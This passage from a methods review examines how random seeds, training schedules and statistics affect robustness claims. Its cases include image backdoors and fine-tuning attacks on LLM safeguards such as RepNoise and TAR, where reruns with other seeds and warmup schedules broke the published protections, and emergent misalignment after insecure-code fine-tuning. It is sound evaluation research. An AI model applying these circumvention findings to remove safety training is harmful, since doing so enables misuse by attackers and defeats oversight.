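The schedule's effect does not cancel out of a comparison between defences if the schedule also changes how well they remove the backdoor. Fine-tuning, fine-pruning and NAD removed the backdoor from annealed BadNets networks in all 33 combinations of seed and defence, but from networks trained at a constant learning rate in only 15 of 33. When defences were ranked by average rating, 12 of the 28 pairs switched order between the two schedules, and fine-tuning fell from third place to last. BackdoorBench's default settings for BadNets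 include annealing, so its leaderboard was not affected, but the result shows that an unsuitable schedule can change a ranking even within a single attack.

### Whether truncation adds seed variance

WaNet's backdoor installed in 8 of 11 runs as shipped and in 11 of 11 with annealing. This suggests, but does not establish, that the shortened schedule makes the attack depend more on the seed. If the schedule made no difference, all three failures would still occur in the same group about 21% of the time (Fisher's exact test, two-sided p ≈ 0.21).

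Xu and colleagues also trained WaNet five times under each schedule in several other settings. The table shows how many runs had an ASR of at least 90%.

| Setting | Installed, constant learning rate | Installed, annealed |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 10% poisoned | 8 of 11 | 11 of 11 |
| CIFAR-10, 5% poisoned | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| CIFAR-10, 1% poisoned | 2 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG19-BN network | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
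| CIFAR-100 | 1 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

Across these settings, WaNet installed in 19 of 31 runs without annealing and 30 of 31 with it. An exact test that compares the schedules within each setting gives p ≈ 0.001, although nobody planned this pooled test in advance. Annealing probably helps WaNet install in BackdoorBench, but the result may not extend beyond that combination. In BackdoorBox, WaNet and BadNets both installed in all five runs under each schedule. In BackdoorBench, BadNets at 5% poisoning installed in four of five runs under each schedule. Xu and colleagues did not train WaNet for its original 1,000 epochs, so their experiment tested the effect of omitting annealing but not the effect of shorter training.

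The confidence intervals for the twins are better evidence about seed variance. Each of the four intervals is based on eleven seeds, so its width is proportional to the standard deviation between seeds. For both WaNet and BadNets, the widths imply a standard deviation of about 0.5 points with a constant learning rate and 0.13 points with annealing. With eleven seeds per group, this fourfold difference is too large to attribute to chance. Leaving out annealing therefore shifted the measured effect in this experiment and also made it noisier, and using more seeds would have reduced only the noise.

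### Safeguards against harmful fine-tuning

The training budget matters even more when an attacker chooses it. The weights of open-weight language models are public, so anyone can train a model further to make it comply with harmful requests. Some defences applied before release are designed to make that training ineffective. Others are designed to make it ruin the model's general abilities, so that the model is of little use to the attacker.

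Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Steps Further*, surveyed fifteen such defences and argued that each protects only against a limited attacker, such as one who takes only a few training steps or changes the weights only slightly. They tested six of the defences on four open-weight models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They attacked each of the 24 defended models in three ways, which gave 72 runs, and evaluated every run at 21 checkpoints. An automated judge rated answers to 1,000 harmful prompts on a scale from 0 to 1, giving higher scores to answers that would be more useful to someone trying to cause harm.

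All 72 defended models were more harmful at the end of the attack than at release. Scores rose by 0.372 on average, with increases from 0.022 to 0.520. In the strongest test on Llama 3.1, the six defended models finished between 0.515 and 0.527 and the undefended model at 0.528, so the scores at the final checkpoint hardly showed which models had a defence.

The exception was the model Zephyr with a defence called VAA. Its harmfulness never rose above 0.069 in the three attacks. But the defended model was also less capable before the attack began, averaging 42.5% on four standard tests, compared with 66.4% for undefended Zephyr. With VAA on another model, Qwen3, harmfulness rose to 0.363 and then fell to 0.241, while capability dropped from 45.5% to 25.5%. An attacker would have gained some harmful behaviour from Qwen3 but lost much of the model's usefulness.

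Each of the 72 runs used a single seed, so the study cannot measure seed variance. The runs are also not independent, because three attacks share each defended model. If each defended model were as likely to become less harmful as more harmful, the chance that all 24 would become more harmful would be about 1 in 17 million. This somewhat overstates the evidence, because many models started with harmfulness near zero and had little room to become less harmful. The size of the average increase is more convincing than the number of models that became more harmful, because seed noise would have to be very large to produce that increase across six defences and four models.

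A single seed is a bigger problem for the finer comparisons. It cannot support a ranking of the six defences on Llama 3.1, which finished within 0.012 of one another. It also leaves the VAA result uncertain, because the three attacks on Zephyr tested the same defended model, and applying VAA again with another seed might produce a less robust model. Zloczower and colleagues add that their longest attack was finite, so VAA might still fail under a longer one.

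In most runs, the defended and undefended models became more harmful over the same stretch of training. An evaluation that stopped earlier would have found low harmfulness scores with or without a defence. Researchers can credit the defence with protection only if they show that the same attack succeeds on the undefended model within the same training budget.

### Harmful behaviour that appears late

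Stopping fine-tuning early can improve the model as well as the reported result in cases of emergent misalignment. This happens when a language model learns a narrow bad habit in fine-tuning, such as writing insecure code, and then gives harmful or deceptive answers on unrelated subjects. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, fine-tuned each of 12 open models, with 4 to 671 billion parameters, on insecure code and separately on secure code, using two seeds. They compared the two versions on 240 prompts that did not ask for anything harmful, and counted a model as affected if the version trained on insecure code was significantly less aligned.

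Only 2 of the 12 models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, were affected with both seeds. Each has more than 200 billion parameters. Three others were affected with only the second seed, so a study would have found two affected models using the first seed alone and five using the second alone. The insecure versions of those three models scored worse with both seeds, but the difference was significant only with the second.

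Schreiber and Goldstein then looked for the last checkpoint before misalignment became detectable. In five of the seven affected combinations of model and seed, the model had already learned at least 90% of the coding task by that checkpoint. DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93.3% of the task with one seed and 100% with the other by step 8 of 40. In these cases, a short run would have produced nearly all of the intended skill without the detectable misalignment that appeared in the full run.

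The safe stopping point also varied with the seed. For Qwen3-235B it was step 24 with one seed and step 12 with the other, so stopping at step 24 would have been too late for the second run. At step 12 the second run had learned only 75.1% of the task. "Safe" here means that the test found no significant difference, so a larger test might have detected misalignment earlier.

Early stopping worked less well when the training material was closer to the behaviour being tested. All 12 models fine-tuned on reckless medical advice became misaligned, on average after learning only 38.6% of the task. No checkpoint avoided misalignment while keeping at least 90% of the task. Schreiber and Goldstein suggest that the medical advice overlaps with the test's questions about safety and harm, so the model learns the task and the misalignment together.

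The number of steps is also only one measure of how much a model has trained. OpenAI's fine-tuning service for GPT-4o does not provide the checkpoints Schreiber and Goldstein needed, so they lowered the learning rate instead. This removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the task performance.

### When a short budget is the right one

A short budget is appropriate when the claim is about that budget. In the invented example, a developer who can afford only ten epochs should choose method A, whatever B would reach after sixty. The comparison should use learning-rate schedules designed for ten epochs rather than the first ten epochs of a longer run, when the learning rate has not yet come down. Zloczower and colleagues similarly note that their early checkpoints come from a schedule planned for the full attack, so these checkpoints do not show how little training an attacker would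 need.

A fixed budget also makes sense when someone other than the attacker controls the training. A company that offers fine-tuning as a service can limit how long its customers train, and can reasonably ask whether a safeguard holds up to that limit. There is no such limit for a model with published weights, so a safeguard that survives a short attack may only delay an attacker who trains for longer.

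A short run is better evidence that an attack works than that a defence does. If an attack succeeds after two epochs, the weakness is real at that training budget, and an attacker who controls the training can stop there. If it fails, it may need more training.

Defenders sometimes receive an undertrained network. Fine-tuning a WaNet network trained at a constant learning rate will improve its accuracy, as Xu and colleagues acknowledge. The gain is useful to the defender, but it is not evidence that a backdoor can be removed without losing accuracy.

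## Published robustness claims that were rerun, and how often papers report repeats

A few researchers have rerun published robustness evaluations with new seeds, and in several cases the conclusion changed. The clearest examples involve safeguards against harmful fine-tuning of open-weight language models.

### Two safeguards attacked with five seeds

RepNoise (representation noising) trains a language model until its internal representations of harmful questions and answers resemble random noise. Its developers reported that a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model trained this way still refused more than 90% of harmful test questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples.

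In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) repeated this evaluation with the same released model, code, data and settings. The original code fed the examples to the model in a fixed order and generated answers without random sampling, so a new seed would have changed nothing. Qi and colleagues shuffled the examples and ran each attack with five seeds. At two of the three learning rates, the highest harmfulness score among the five runs was almost the same as for the Llama model without RepNoise.

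The published scores fell within the range of the new ones, and Qi and colleagues reproduced them when they turned shuffling off. RepNoise's developers had therefore reported accurate scores for one order of the data. But an attacker can try other orders, and some of those broke the safeguard.

TAR (tamper attack resistance) simulates fine-tuning attacks during training and adjusts the model's weights to make them fail. Its developers applied it to an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model to keep attackers from restoring knowledge useful for biological weapons. On a test of 1,273 four-option questions, where guessing gives about 25%, the model scored 71.1% without the safeguard and 28.1% with it. Qi and colleagues reran three of the published attacks, again with five seeds each.

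| Attack on TAR | Published accuracy after the attack | Highest accuracy in five runs |
|---|---|---|
| Batches of 32, constant learning rate | Near guessing | Over 60% |
| Batches of 64, constant learning rate | About 45% | Over 60% |
| Batches of 64, learning rate raised over the first 30 steps | Near guessing | Over 60% |

The published accuracies again lay within the range of the five runs. For the first and third attacks, changing only the seed could shift the result by about 35 points, from a safeguard that seemed intact to one that had lost most of its effect.

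TAR's code was set to shuffle the data, but Qi and colleagues found that a later step could restore the fixed order or replace the experimenter's seed with a default one. Someone who ran this code with five seeds could have trained on the same order five times and concluded that the result was stable.

Part of the variation came from the attacks. With a constant learning rate, the first few steps of fine-tuning a TAR model produced enormous gradients, and the error shot up. Qi and colleagues suspect that the resulting jumps in the weights damaged the model, which would make an attack fail for reasons other than missing knowledge. When they raised the learning rate gradually over 100 steps and then lowered it along a cosine curve, the attack recovered most of the accuracy far more consistently. Attacks on RepNoise also became stronger and steadier when Qi and colleagues replaced the original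 training program with a widely used standard one. The original wrongly counted errors on padding, the filler that makes short texts as long as the others in a batch. A wide spread in results between an attack's seeds can therefore mean that the attack is badly tuned and that the safeguard is weaker than even the average result suggests.

Qi and colleagues recommend reporting the worst result for the defender over several seeds, because defenders can't control which seed an attacker uses. If an attack succeeds with probability $q$ on each seed, an attacker who tries $k$ independent seeds succeeds at least once with probability

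$$1-(1-q)^k.$$

An attack that works on one seed in five has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries. The average over seeds gives the success rate only for an attacker who tries once. The worst result tends to get worse as researchers add seeds, so a fair comparison of two safeguards requires the same number of attempts on each.

All of these runs attacked models the developers had already released. They are enough to refute a claim that those models were durable, but they don't show how much RepNoise or TAR would vary if their developers trained the safeguard again.

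### A ranking that came from the first seed

In a later comparison, RepNoise's advantage over another safeguard disappeared when the researchers added two seeds. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026) presents BECON, which reshapes the error surface around a model's weights so that training on harmful examples progresses slowly. The researchers protected Llama 2 with BECON, RepNoise or TAR and then fine-tuned it on harmful examples, varying either the number of epochs or the learning rate. A moderation model checked the answers to 699 malicious questions, and the harmful score is the percentage of answers it flagged, so a lower score means a better safeguard.

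Nguyen and colleagues used one seed for their main results in this comparison. RepNoise scored lower than BECON in two settings, after 20 epochs and at a learning rate of $5\times10^{-5}$, so they repeated both with two more seeds.

| Setting | Safeguard | First seed | Second seed | Third seed | Mean | SD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 epochs | RepNoise | 15.74 | 44.35 | 36.91 | 32.33 | 14.84 |
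| 20 epochs | BECON | 27.47 | 24.61 | 24.57 | 25.55 | 1.66 |
| Learning rate $5\times10^{-5}$ | RepNoise | 9.63 | 46.21 | 42.20 | 32.68 | 20.06 |
| Learning rate $5\times10^{-5}$ | BECON | 34.33 | 33.05 | 32.90 | 33.43 | 0.79 |

With the first seed, RepNoise is ahead of BECON by 11.7 and 24.7 points in the two settings. With the second and third seeds, it is behind in both settings, by 9.3 to 19.7 points. Averaged over all three seeds, BECON is ahead after 20 epochs and the two are nearly level at the higher learning rate, but with only three runs the interval around each difference is wide.

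Random variation in the answers to 699 questions could produce a standard deviation of at most about 1.8 points at these average scores. BECON's spread is within that limit, so its three runs may not differ in quality. RepNoise's spread is eight to eleven times the limit. The seeds may have changed how well the model learned the safeguard, how well the attack worked, or both, but the scores don't show which.

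RepNoise's score was also about to rise steeply in these settings, from 15.74 after 20 epochs to 43.35 after 50 with the first seed. If the attack succeeded slightly earlier with another seed, the score at epoch 20 could be much higher, such as 44.35. But a steep rise doesn't always produce large differences between seeds. BECON's score rose from 3.43 after 10 epochs to 50.21 after 50, and its results were similar across seeds.

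After seeing the first results, Nguyen and colleagues chose to repeat two settings in which their own method, BECON, had lost to RepNoise. An unusually good score in one run tends to be followed by a worse one, so RepNoise was likely to lose ground. The first seed's scores are also biased evidence, because they influenced which settings were repeated. On the two new seeds alone, BECON led by 16 points after 20 epochs and by 11 points at the higher learning rate. These leads are larger than the three-seed averages suggest, but they rest on only two runs per method.

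Nguyen and colleagues did not repeat any of the settings in this comparison that BECON had won, even though BECON might have won those by chance. They also did not repeat two other settings, in which RepNoise had scored lower than BECON: training for 50 epochs (43.35 against 50.21) and a learning rate of $5\times10^{-4}$ (52.36 against 54.79). BECON led by 3.3 points after 100 epochs, which would be weak evidence of an advantage if RepNoise's scores still varied as much as they did at epoch 20, but they may vary less once the attack has largely succeeded.

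A single seed can mislead even when a method is fairly stable. The same paper also compares BECON with Booster, another safeguard that limits how much one harmful training step can achieve. After 20 epochs, Booster scored 24.32, which was 3.15 points better than BECON's first seed but within 0.3 points of BECON's other two seeds.

Some results hold up when experiments are repeated. Nguyen and colleagues tested one component of BECON by itself on a Qwen2 model, in a setting where a company fine-tunes the model on customer data that contain some harmful examples. With three seeds, the component lowered the average harmful score by 10.92 to 26.57 points on three tasks. The standard deviation between seeds was at most 1.47 points, less than a seventh of the smallest reduction. In a May 2026 comparison of attacks on language models, repeated sampling changed the measured attack success rates (ASRs)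 but not the ranking of the attacks.

### An attack run 16 times

DEEPSEC is a platform with uniform implementations of many attacks on image classifiers and defences against them. Its developers compared these without reporting error bars. In *A critique of the DEEPSEC Platform for Security Analysis* (2019), Carlini ran DEEPSEC's version of the FGSM attack 16 times and found an average attack success rate of 32.7%, with a standard deviation of 6.8 points.

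If two equally strong attacks both vary this much, the difference between one run of each has a standard deviation of $6.8\sqrt{2}\approx 9.6$ points. Chance is an unlikely explanation only for gaps of about 19 points or more. Carlini concluded that many of the comparisons between pairs of attacks would not be statistically significant.

DEEPSEC's main problem was a faulty implementation of the FGSM attack. DEEPSEC reported an attack success rate of 30.4% for FGSM on MNIST, close to the average of the 16 runs, but Carlini's own implementation reached 66% on the same model. More runs of the faulty version would have made the estimate more precise, but it would still have been too low.

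DEEPSEC also stopped adversarial training with PGD after 20 epochs, although the training needed 83 to converge. It concluded that a weaker form of adversarial training worked better, contradicting earlier research. Carlini suggests that the short training may have contributed to this result, along with an incorrect loss function and a network that was too small.

### Eleven papers without confidence intervals

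These reruns do not show what share of published claims would fail, because researchers are more likely to rerun results they already doubt. Audits of what papers report avoid that problem, but they can only show which claims lack evidence of stability.

Le and Cao surveyed eleven papers from 2019 to 2026 that propose ways to increase certified robustness. None gives a confidence interval. The largest improvement in each paper ranges from 2.04 to 9.85 points, with a median of 5. In Le and Cao's own experiment, the largest standard deviations between seeds were 28.9 points on MNIST and 11.8 on Mars Frost. All eleven improvements are smaller than both, so Le and Cao argue that published gains in certified robustness are probably unconvincing.

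The Mars Frost figure is weaker support for this argument than it seems. Le and Cao tested whether the true standard deviation exceeds 8.5 points, the second-largest improvement, and obtained a p-value of 0.0456. But the standard deviation of 11.8 points was the highest of those at six perturbation limits, and a p-value that close to 0.05 is no longer persuasive after correcting for that selection. At the other five limits the standard deviation was 4.9 to 6.3 points, and five of the eleven improvements are larger than that.

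It is also doubtful that either figure applies to the surveyed papers, because Le and Cao's small networks were not trained to be certifiable, while the surveyed papers propose methods designed for certification, in one case for networks with a billion parameters. Several of these methods limit how steeply a network's outputs can change with its input. This might make the networks vary much less between seeds, but we can't tell without repeated runs of those methods.

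Whether a gain could be due to chance depends on the number of runs as well as the standard deviation, so Le and Cao's comparison of a gain with a standard deviation would be inadequate even if the standard deviation came from the right networks. If each method is run once, the difference between two equally good methods has a standard deviation about 1.4 times that of a single method, which makes their test too lenient. Averaging many runs per method gives more precise results, so even a gain smaller than the standard deviation of a single method can be well established.

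It is fair to criticize the papers for omitting intervals, however much their results vary between runs. But a paper can report an average over several runs without an interval, so the omission doesn't prove that the researchers ran everything once. Le and Cao do not explain how they chose the eleven papers. If they chose them at random, up to 24% of such papers could still report an interval, even though none of the eleven did (one-sided 95% limit).

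### Audits of backdoor research

The six evaluation protocols that Xu and colleagues audited did not report how many seeds had a working backdoor. They also lacked a matching network without a backdoor as a control, and repeating the experiment with more seeds would not make up for that.

Xu and colleagues also describe the entries on BackdoorBench's public leaderboard as single-seed results. This is a particular concern for WaNet, whose backdoor sometimes fails to install with the benchmark's own settings. If several defences started from the same failed network, that failure would skew all their averages.

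Abad and colleagues reviewed 183 papers from nine major security and AI conferences. They recorded features such as each paper's datasets, attacks, metrics and threat assumptions, but not the number of repeated runs, so the share of robustness papers that report repeats remains unknown. They recommend repeating runs because the results of their own ten trials were unstable.

About 80% of the papers in their survey come with source code, so others could often run the missing repeats. But only about 5% report how long the defence takes to run, so readers can't easily judge whether more seeds would have been practical for the original researchers.

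### When compute is the reason for one seed

Nguyen and colleagues explain that they used a single seed in the open-weight comparison to reduce compute. Applying the three safeguards once took 11 hours: 5.7 for BECON, 2.7 for TAR and 2.6 for RepNoise. Two more seeds would have added 22 hours, plus the time for the attacks. They attacked each safeguard in eleven settings, so about the same number of attacks would have covered four settings with three seeds each.

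Qi and colleagues' estimates show a similar trade-off for RepNoise. An attack with 1,000 harmful examples takes about $8.8\times10^{15}$ arithmetic operations, and one with 10,000 examples takes about $9.0\times10^{16}$. Ten seeds of the smaller attack take about as much compute as one seed of the larger. The larger attack is still worth running, because a safeguard may withstand a short attack and fail under a longer one. But researchers with enough compute for it can usually run several seeds of the smaller attack as well.

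Compute is a more serious obstacle in broad comparisons. A study with one training run for each of 104 model-dataset pairs would need 208 more runs to give every pair three seeds. Abad and colleagues used more than 170 days of computing time for 2,798 successful experiments. Running each experiment ten times would have taken more than four and a half years. They limited their ten-trial check to one attack on one dataset and network.

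Real expense explains why repeats are missing, but it doesn't make a single result more reliable. A researcher who can repeat only a few settings learns more about how much results usually vary by choosing the settings at random, or before seeing any results, than by choosing those with surprising outcomes.

### When a pilot shows little variation

Some researchers run several seeds in a small pilot, find little variation and then use one seed for the main experiment, as in the study of decision boundaries described earlier. Such a pilot is useful only if it measures the same quantity as the main experiment. For example, a pilot that measured only clean accuracy on Le and Cao's MNIST networks would have missed the wide spread in certified robustness.

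The pilot also has to include every method in the comparison. If Nguyen and colleagues had tried three seeds of BECON alone, they would have found standard deviations below 2 points and could reasonably have decided that one seed was enough. RepNoise, the comparison method, varied at least about ten times as much in the same settings. Researchers are more likely to have tuned their own method until it is stable, so a pilot of that method alone may be the least informative.

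A short pilot can miss occasional failures as well. If WaNet fails to install in 3 of every 11 runs, three seeds will all succeed with a probability of

$$\left(\frac{8}{11}\right)^3\approx 38\%.$$

A researcher whose three runs all succeeded would see ASRs within a few points of one another and have no evidence that another seed could give 37%.

A pilot is more convincing when the effect is many times larger than the variation measured across seeds, and when the task and method stay the same. Nguyen and colleagues' test of one BECON component on Qwen2 meets these conditions. If they had run one more task of the same kind with a single seed, a 20-point reduction would have been hard to attribute to the seed.

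### When many settings agree

Researchers may also argue that a result is reliable because it appears in many settings, even with only one seed per setting. This holds only if chance affects each setting independently, which it doesn't when, for example, every setting is a different attack on the same trained safeguard.

Suppose each measured score contains a random error shared by all settings, with variance $\sigma_s^2$, and a separate error for each setting, with variance $\sigma_e^2$. The average over $m$ settings then has the variance

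$$\sigma_s^2+\frac{\sigma_e^2}{m}.$$

If the error shared across settings has a standard deviation of 15 points and the error specific to each setting has a standard deviation of 5, a single score has a standard deviation of 15.8 points. Averaging over five settings lowers this only to 15.2, while averaging over five independent seeds in one setting would lower it to 7.1.

RepNoise's results with the first seed look like an example. Its harmful scores were all between 9.6 and 16.3 across five settings, which covered 5 to 20 epochs and three learning rates. When Nguyen and colleagues repeated two of these settings, every new score was between 36.9 and 46.2. If all five original scores came from attacks on the same RepNoise model, one lucky training run could explain their agreement, which a reader could easily have taken as a sign that RepNoise was dependable against modest attacks.

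The TAR paper tested 28 fine-tuning attacks and reported that the safeguard withstood most of them. In the biological-weapons case, 20 of the 28 used the same type of fine-tuning on the same dataset, with changes to settings such as the learning rate and batch size. Qi and colleagues reran three of the 28 attacks with five seeds, and all three reached over 60% accuracy at least once. The original tests varied many settings but did not show how much each result depended on the order of the data.

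Agreement between settings is stronger evidence when the settings use separately trained models. For example, the 24 defended models in Zloczower and colleagues' study were trained separately, and all of them became more harmful under attack. A lucky training run could affect one of those models without affecting the other 23.

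## What one, three or ten runs can establish

A measured robustness score depends on the method and on several kinds of random variation. Extra seeds, checkpoints and test inputs each reduce a different kind, so the precision of a result depends on which of these a researcher adds.

### The parts of a measured score

Suppose a researcher measures the attack success rate (ASR) at one checkpoint of one run. A simple model splits the result $Y$ into four parts:

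$$Y=\mu+S+C+E.$$

The method effect $\mu$ is the average ASR over all the seeds the researcher might have used. The seed effect $S$ is the distance between this run's usual level and that average. The checkpoint effect $C$ is the fluctuation at the moment training stopped, and $E$ is the test-sampling error, which comes from testing on a limited set of inputs. If the three random parts are independent, their variances add up. With $m$ test inputs and an ASR of $p$,

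$$\mathrm{Var}(Y)=\sigma_S^2+\sigma_C^2+\frac{p(1-p)}{m}.$$

Only the last term contains $m$, so a larger test set shrinks only that term. The table shows an invented case with an ASR near 50% and standard deviations of 6 points between seeds and 2 points between checkpoints. The table assumes that checkpoints fluctuate independently and that every measurement uses the same test prompts.

| Runs | Checkpoints per run | Test prompts | SD of the average (points) |
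|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 100 | 8.1 |
| 1 | 1 | 10,000 | 6.3 |
| 1 | 10 | 10,000 | 6.1 |
| 10 | 1 | 10,000 | 2.1 |

Only new runs reduce the uncertainty caused by the seed. Using a hundred times as many test prompts removes less than a quarter of the total uncertainty, and using ten checkpoints removes almost none of the rest.

A single run also gives no estimate of how large the seed effect is. The usual estimate of a variance, $s^2$, is the sum of the squared distances of the $n$ results from their mean $\bar x$, divided by $n-1$, which for one run is zero divided by zero. Evaluating the same model again, or evaluating late checkpoints of the same run, doesn't help because all the results contain the same $S$. In the example, ten checkpoints would differ from one another by about 2 points. A researcher who treated them as ten runs would calculate an uncertainty of $2/\sqrt{10}\approx0.6$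 points, when the true figure is 6.1. Krishnamachari recommends reducing each run to one number before calculating any interval.

New runs can also share some of their luck. If $n$ results each have variance $\sigma^2$ and an average correlation of $\rho$, their mean has the variance

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}+\frac{n-1}{n}\,\rho\,\sigma^2.$$

Runs become correlated when they share a data split or a single search for training settings. If the correlation between runs is $\rho=0.1$, the mean of even a thousand runs is less precise than the mean of ten independent ones. Bouthillier and colleagues measured this loss of precision on five tasks. When they varied only the initial weights, the average of up to 100 runs was at best as precise as the average of about two runs that varied everything, including the search for settings. When they varied everything except that search, the average was as precise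 as that of 2 to 100 fully independent runs, depending on the task. Doing 100 runs this way took 21 hours, compared with 1,070 hours when they repeated the search for each run.

### An interval from a few runs

The mean of $n$ independent runs has a standard deviation of $\sigma/\sqrt n$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of a single run. If researchers knew $\sigma$, they could add and subtract 1.96 of these standard deviations to get a 95% confidence interval. In practice they have to use the estimate $s$, which may be far too low or too high. For normally distributed results, the ratio

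$$T=\frac{\bar x-\mu}{s/\sqrt n}$$

follows Student's t distribution with $n-1$ degrees of freedom, which has heavier tails than the normal curve. Let $t$ be the value that $T$ exceeds in size only 5% of the time. Rearranging $|T|\leq t$ gives the t-interval,

$$\bar x\pm t\,\frac{s}{\sqrt n}.$$

| Runs | $t$ | Half-width of the interval | 95% interval for $\sigma$ itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12.71 | 8.98$s$ | 0.45$s$ to 32$s$ |
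| 3 | 4.30 | 2.48$s$ | 0.52$s$ to 6.3$s$ |
| 5 | 2.78 | 1.24$s$ | 0.60$s$ to 2.9$s$ |
| 10 | 2.26 | 0.72$s$ | 0.69$s$ to 1.8$s$ |
| 20 | 2.09 | 0.47$s$ | 0.76$s$ to 1.5$s$ |

Increasing the number of runs from three to five halves the width of the confidence interval. If all the runs use the same test set, the interval accounts for variation between seeds but not for variation due to the choice of test inputs.

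Nguyen and colleagues report their three-seed results as a mean plus or minus one standard deviation. The standard deviation describes the spread of the runs, but readers can easily mistake this range for a confidence interval. For three normally distributed results, the range $\bar x\pm s$ contains the true mean in only 77% of experiments. The mean plus or minus one standard error, $s/\sqrt n$, contains it in 58%.

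In their comparison of the safeguards RepNoise and BECON, the order changed after the first seed. After 20 epochs of the attack, RepNoise's harmful score minus BECON's was −11.73, 19.74 and 12.34 points for the three seeds, where positive differences favour BECON. The mean is 6.8 points and the standard deviation 16.5, so the 95% interval for the mean is $6.8\pm2.48\times16.5$, or about −34 to 48. Three seeds are enough to show that the ranking varies with the seed, but not which safeguard is better on average.

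This calculation assumes that runs with the same seed label form matched pairs, which Nguyen and colleagues don't state. Treating the two sets as unrelated gives an interval of about −29 to 43, which leads to the same conclusion.

The t-interval can fail badly when a method sometimes breaks down completely. In the eleven WaNet runs described earlier, eight backdoors installed with ASRs of 93.8% to 98.8%, and three failures pulled the mean down to about 86%. Three successful runs with ASRs of 94%, 96% and 98% would give an interval of 91% to 101%, which excludes that mean and includes impossible values above 100%. If 3 in 11 installations fail in the long run, three runs have a 38% chance of all succeeding, so a nominal 95% interval would miss the mean in at least 38% of three-run experiments.

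### How many runs a difference needs

Statistical power is the chance that an experiment detects a difference that really exists. Suppose two methods differ by $\Delta$ and each varies between seeds with standard deviation $\sigma$. With $n$ independent runs per method, the measured difference has a standard deviation of $\sigma\sqrt{2/n}$. A two-sided test at the 5% level requires the measured difference to exceed 1.96 of these standard deviations. For this to happen 80% of the time, the true difference has to lie another 0.84 standard deviations beyond that threshold, which gives

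$$n\approx2(1.96+0.84)^2\left(\frac{\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2\approx15.7\left(\frac{\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2.$$

With a standard deviation of 6 points, detecting a 5-point difference takes about 23 runs per method. Detecting half that difference takes four times as many.

The formula is slightly optimistic for small $n$ because it treats $\sigma$ as known. The next table uses the t-test instead, again with a standard deviation of 6 points.

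| Runs per method | Smallest true difference detected 80% of the time (points) |
|---|---|
| 3 | 18 |
| 5 | 12 |
| 10 | 8 |
| 23 | 5 |

With three runs per method, the test would detect a true difference of 5 points only about one time in eight. Finding no significant difference after three seeds is therefore weak evidence that two methods perform equally well. When the difference is significant in such a small experiment, the estimate of its size will usually be too large.

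In *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018), Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer compared two variants of a reinforcement learning algorithm, which learns by trial and error from rewards, on a simulated running task. Five runs of each variant gave average rewards of 3,523 and 4,905, but the difference was not statistically significant. They calculated that they had a 51% chance of missing a true difference of that size with five runs of each, and a 19% chance with ten. When they ran ten of each, the difference was significant (p = 0.0037).

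Planning the number of runs this way requires an estimate of $\sigma$, and a small pilot often underestimates it. Colas and colleagues considered a five-run pilot whose estimate was 40% too low, which they describe as a large but possible error. For a difference of 0.9 standard deviations, it would lead a researcher to plan 7 runs per method when 17 were necessary. They recommend at least 20 runs in the pilot and more than the calculated number in the main experiment. Few robustness researchers could do that many runs, but they can at least repeat the calculation with a larger $\sigma$ to see how much the required number changes.

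Bouthillier and colleagues simulated comparing one run of each method and declaring a winner if the gap was at least about two standard deviations, the size of a typical published improvement. This rule produced about 10% false positives and missed about 75% of meaningful improvements. They define an improvement as meaningful if the new method beats the old one in at least 75% of matched runs. For normally distributed results with equal spread, that means an average lead of about one standard deviation. They calculated that detecting this lead with 95% power takes 29 runs.

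### When matching seeds helps

A paired comparison runs both methods under the same random conditions and analyses the differences. If the methods have standard deviations $\sigma_A$ and $\sigma_B$ and their results have correlation $\rho$, the variance of the difference is

$$\sigma_D^2=\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2-2\rho\,\sigma_A\sigma_B.$$

The number of pairs needed for 80% power is about $7.8(\sigma_D/\Delta)^2$. If both methods have equal standard deviations, this is $15.7(1-\rho)(\sigma/\Delta)^2$. A correlation of 0.8 would reduce the 23 runs per method in the earlier example to about 5, or slightly more after allowing for the t distribution. For RepNoise and BECON, the formula gives nearly 50 pairs based on the observed mean and standard deviation of the differences, but three differences are a poor basis for planning.

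Pairing helps when the shared conditions make both methods do well or badly together. When two backdoor defences are tested on the same poisoned networks, for example, a network where the backdoor failed to install is an easy case for both, so it doesn't favour either one. Sharing data splits, poisoned examples or test prompts can help in the same way.

Two programs given the same seed number may not train under the same conditions. If one method uses an extra random number during training, its later draws all come from a different point in the sequence, so the two runs may see the data in different orders. Krishnamachari recommends generating the shared conditions once, replaying them for both methods, and giving each method a separate random sequence for its internal choices. Sharing initial weights means little when the two networks have different designs. Even when the designs are identical,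 the benefit of sharing weights may disappear during long training as tiny differences between the runs grow.

Pairing can make the confidence interval wider when there are very few runs. A paired analysis of three runs per method has two degrees of freedom, while an unpaired one has four, so the paired interval is about 55% wider if the correlation between paired runs is zero. With ten runs per method, it is only about 8% wider. Bouthillier and colleagues advise pairing when in doubt, since it may not help much but does no harm, and this advice is sound for experiments with ten runs per method.

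### Bootstrap intervals from few seeds

The bootstrap is a popular alternative to the t-interval because it doesn't assume normal results. A program draws $n$ results at random from the $n$ observed ones, allowing repeats, and calculates their mean. It does this thousands of times and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the means. The method works if the observed runs are a good sample of what other seeds would produce, but a handful of runs often isn't.

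With three runs, a bootstrap resample has a $1/27$, or 3.7%, chance of drawing the lowest result all three times. The percentile method cuts off only 2.5% at each end, so its "95% interval" is the range from the lowest result to the highest. For any symmetric distribution, all three results fall on the same side of the true mean in a quarter of experiments, so the interval covers the mean only 75% of the time. For RepNoise and BECON, it would run from −11.7 to 19.7, less than half the width of the t-interval.

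Colas and colleagues used real results to measure how often statistical tests give false positives. They repeatedly drew two random groups from 42 runs of one algorithm and tested whether the groups differed. Any significant difference was a false positive, since all the runs came from the same algorithm. With five runs per group, the bootstrap produced about 10% false positives instead of the intended 5%. Welch's t-test, which allows the two groups to have different variances, produced slightly more than 5%. They recommend Welch's test over the bootstrap and advise against using the bootstrap with fewer than 20 runs.

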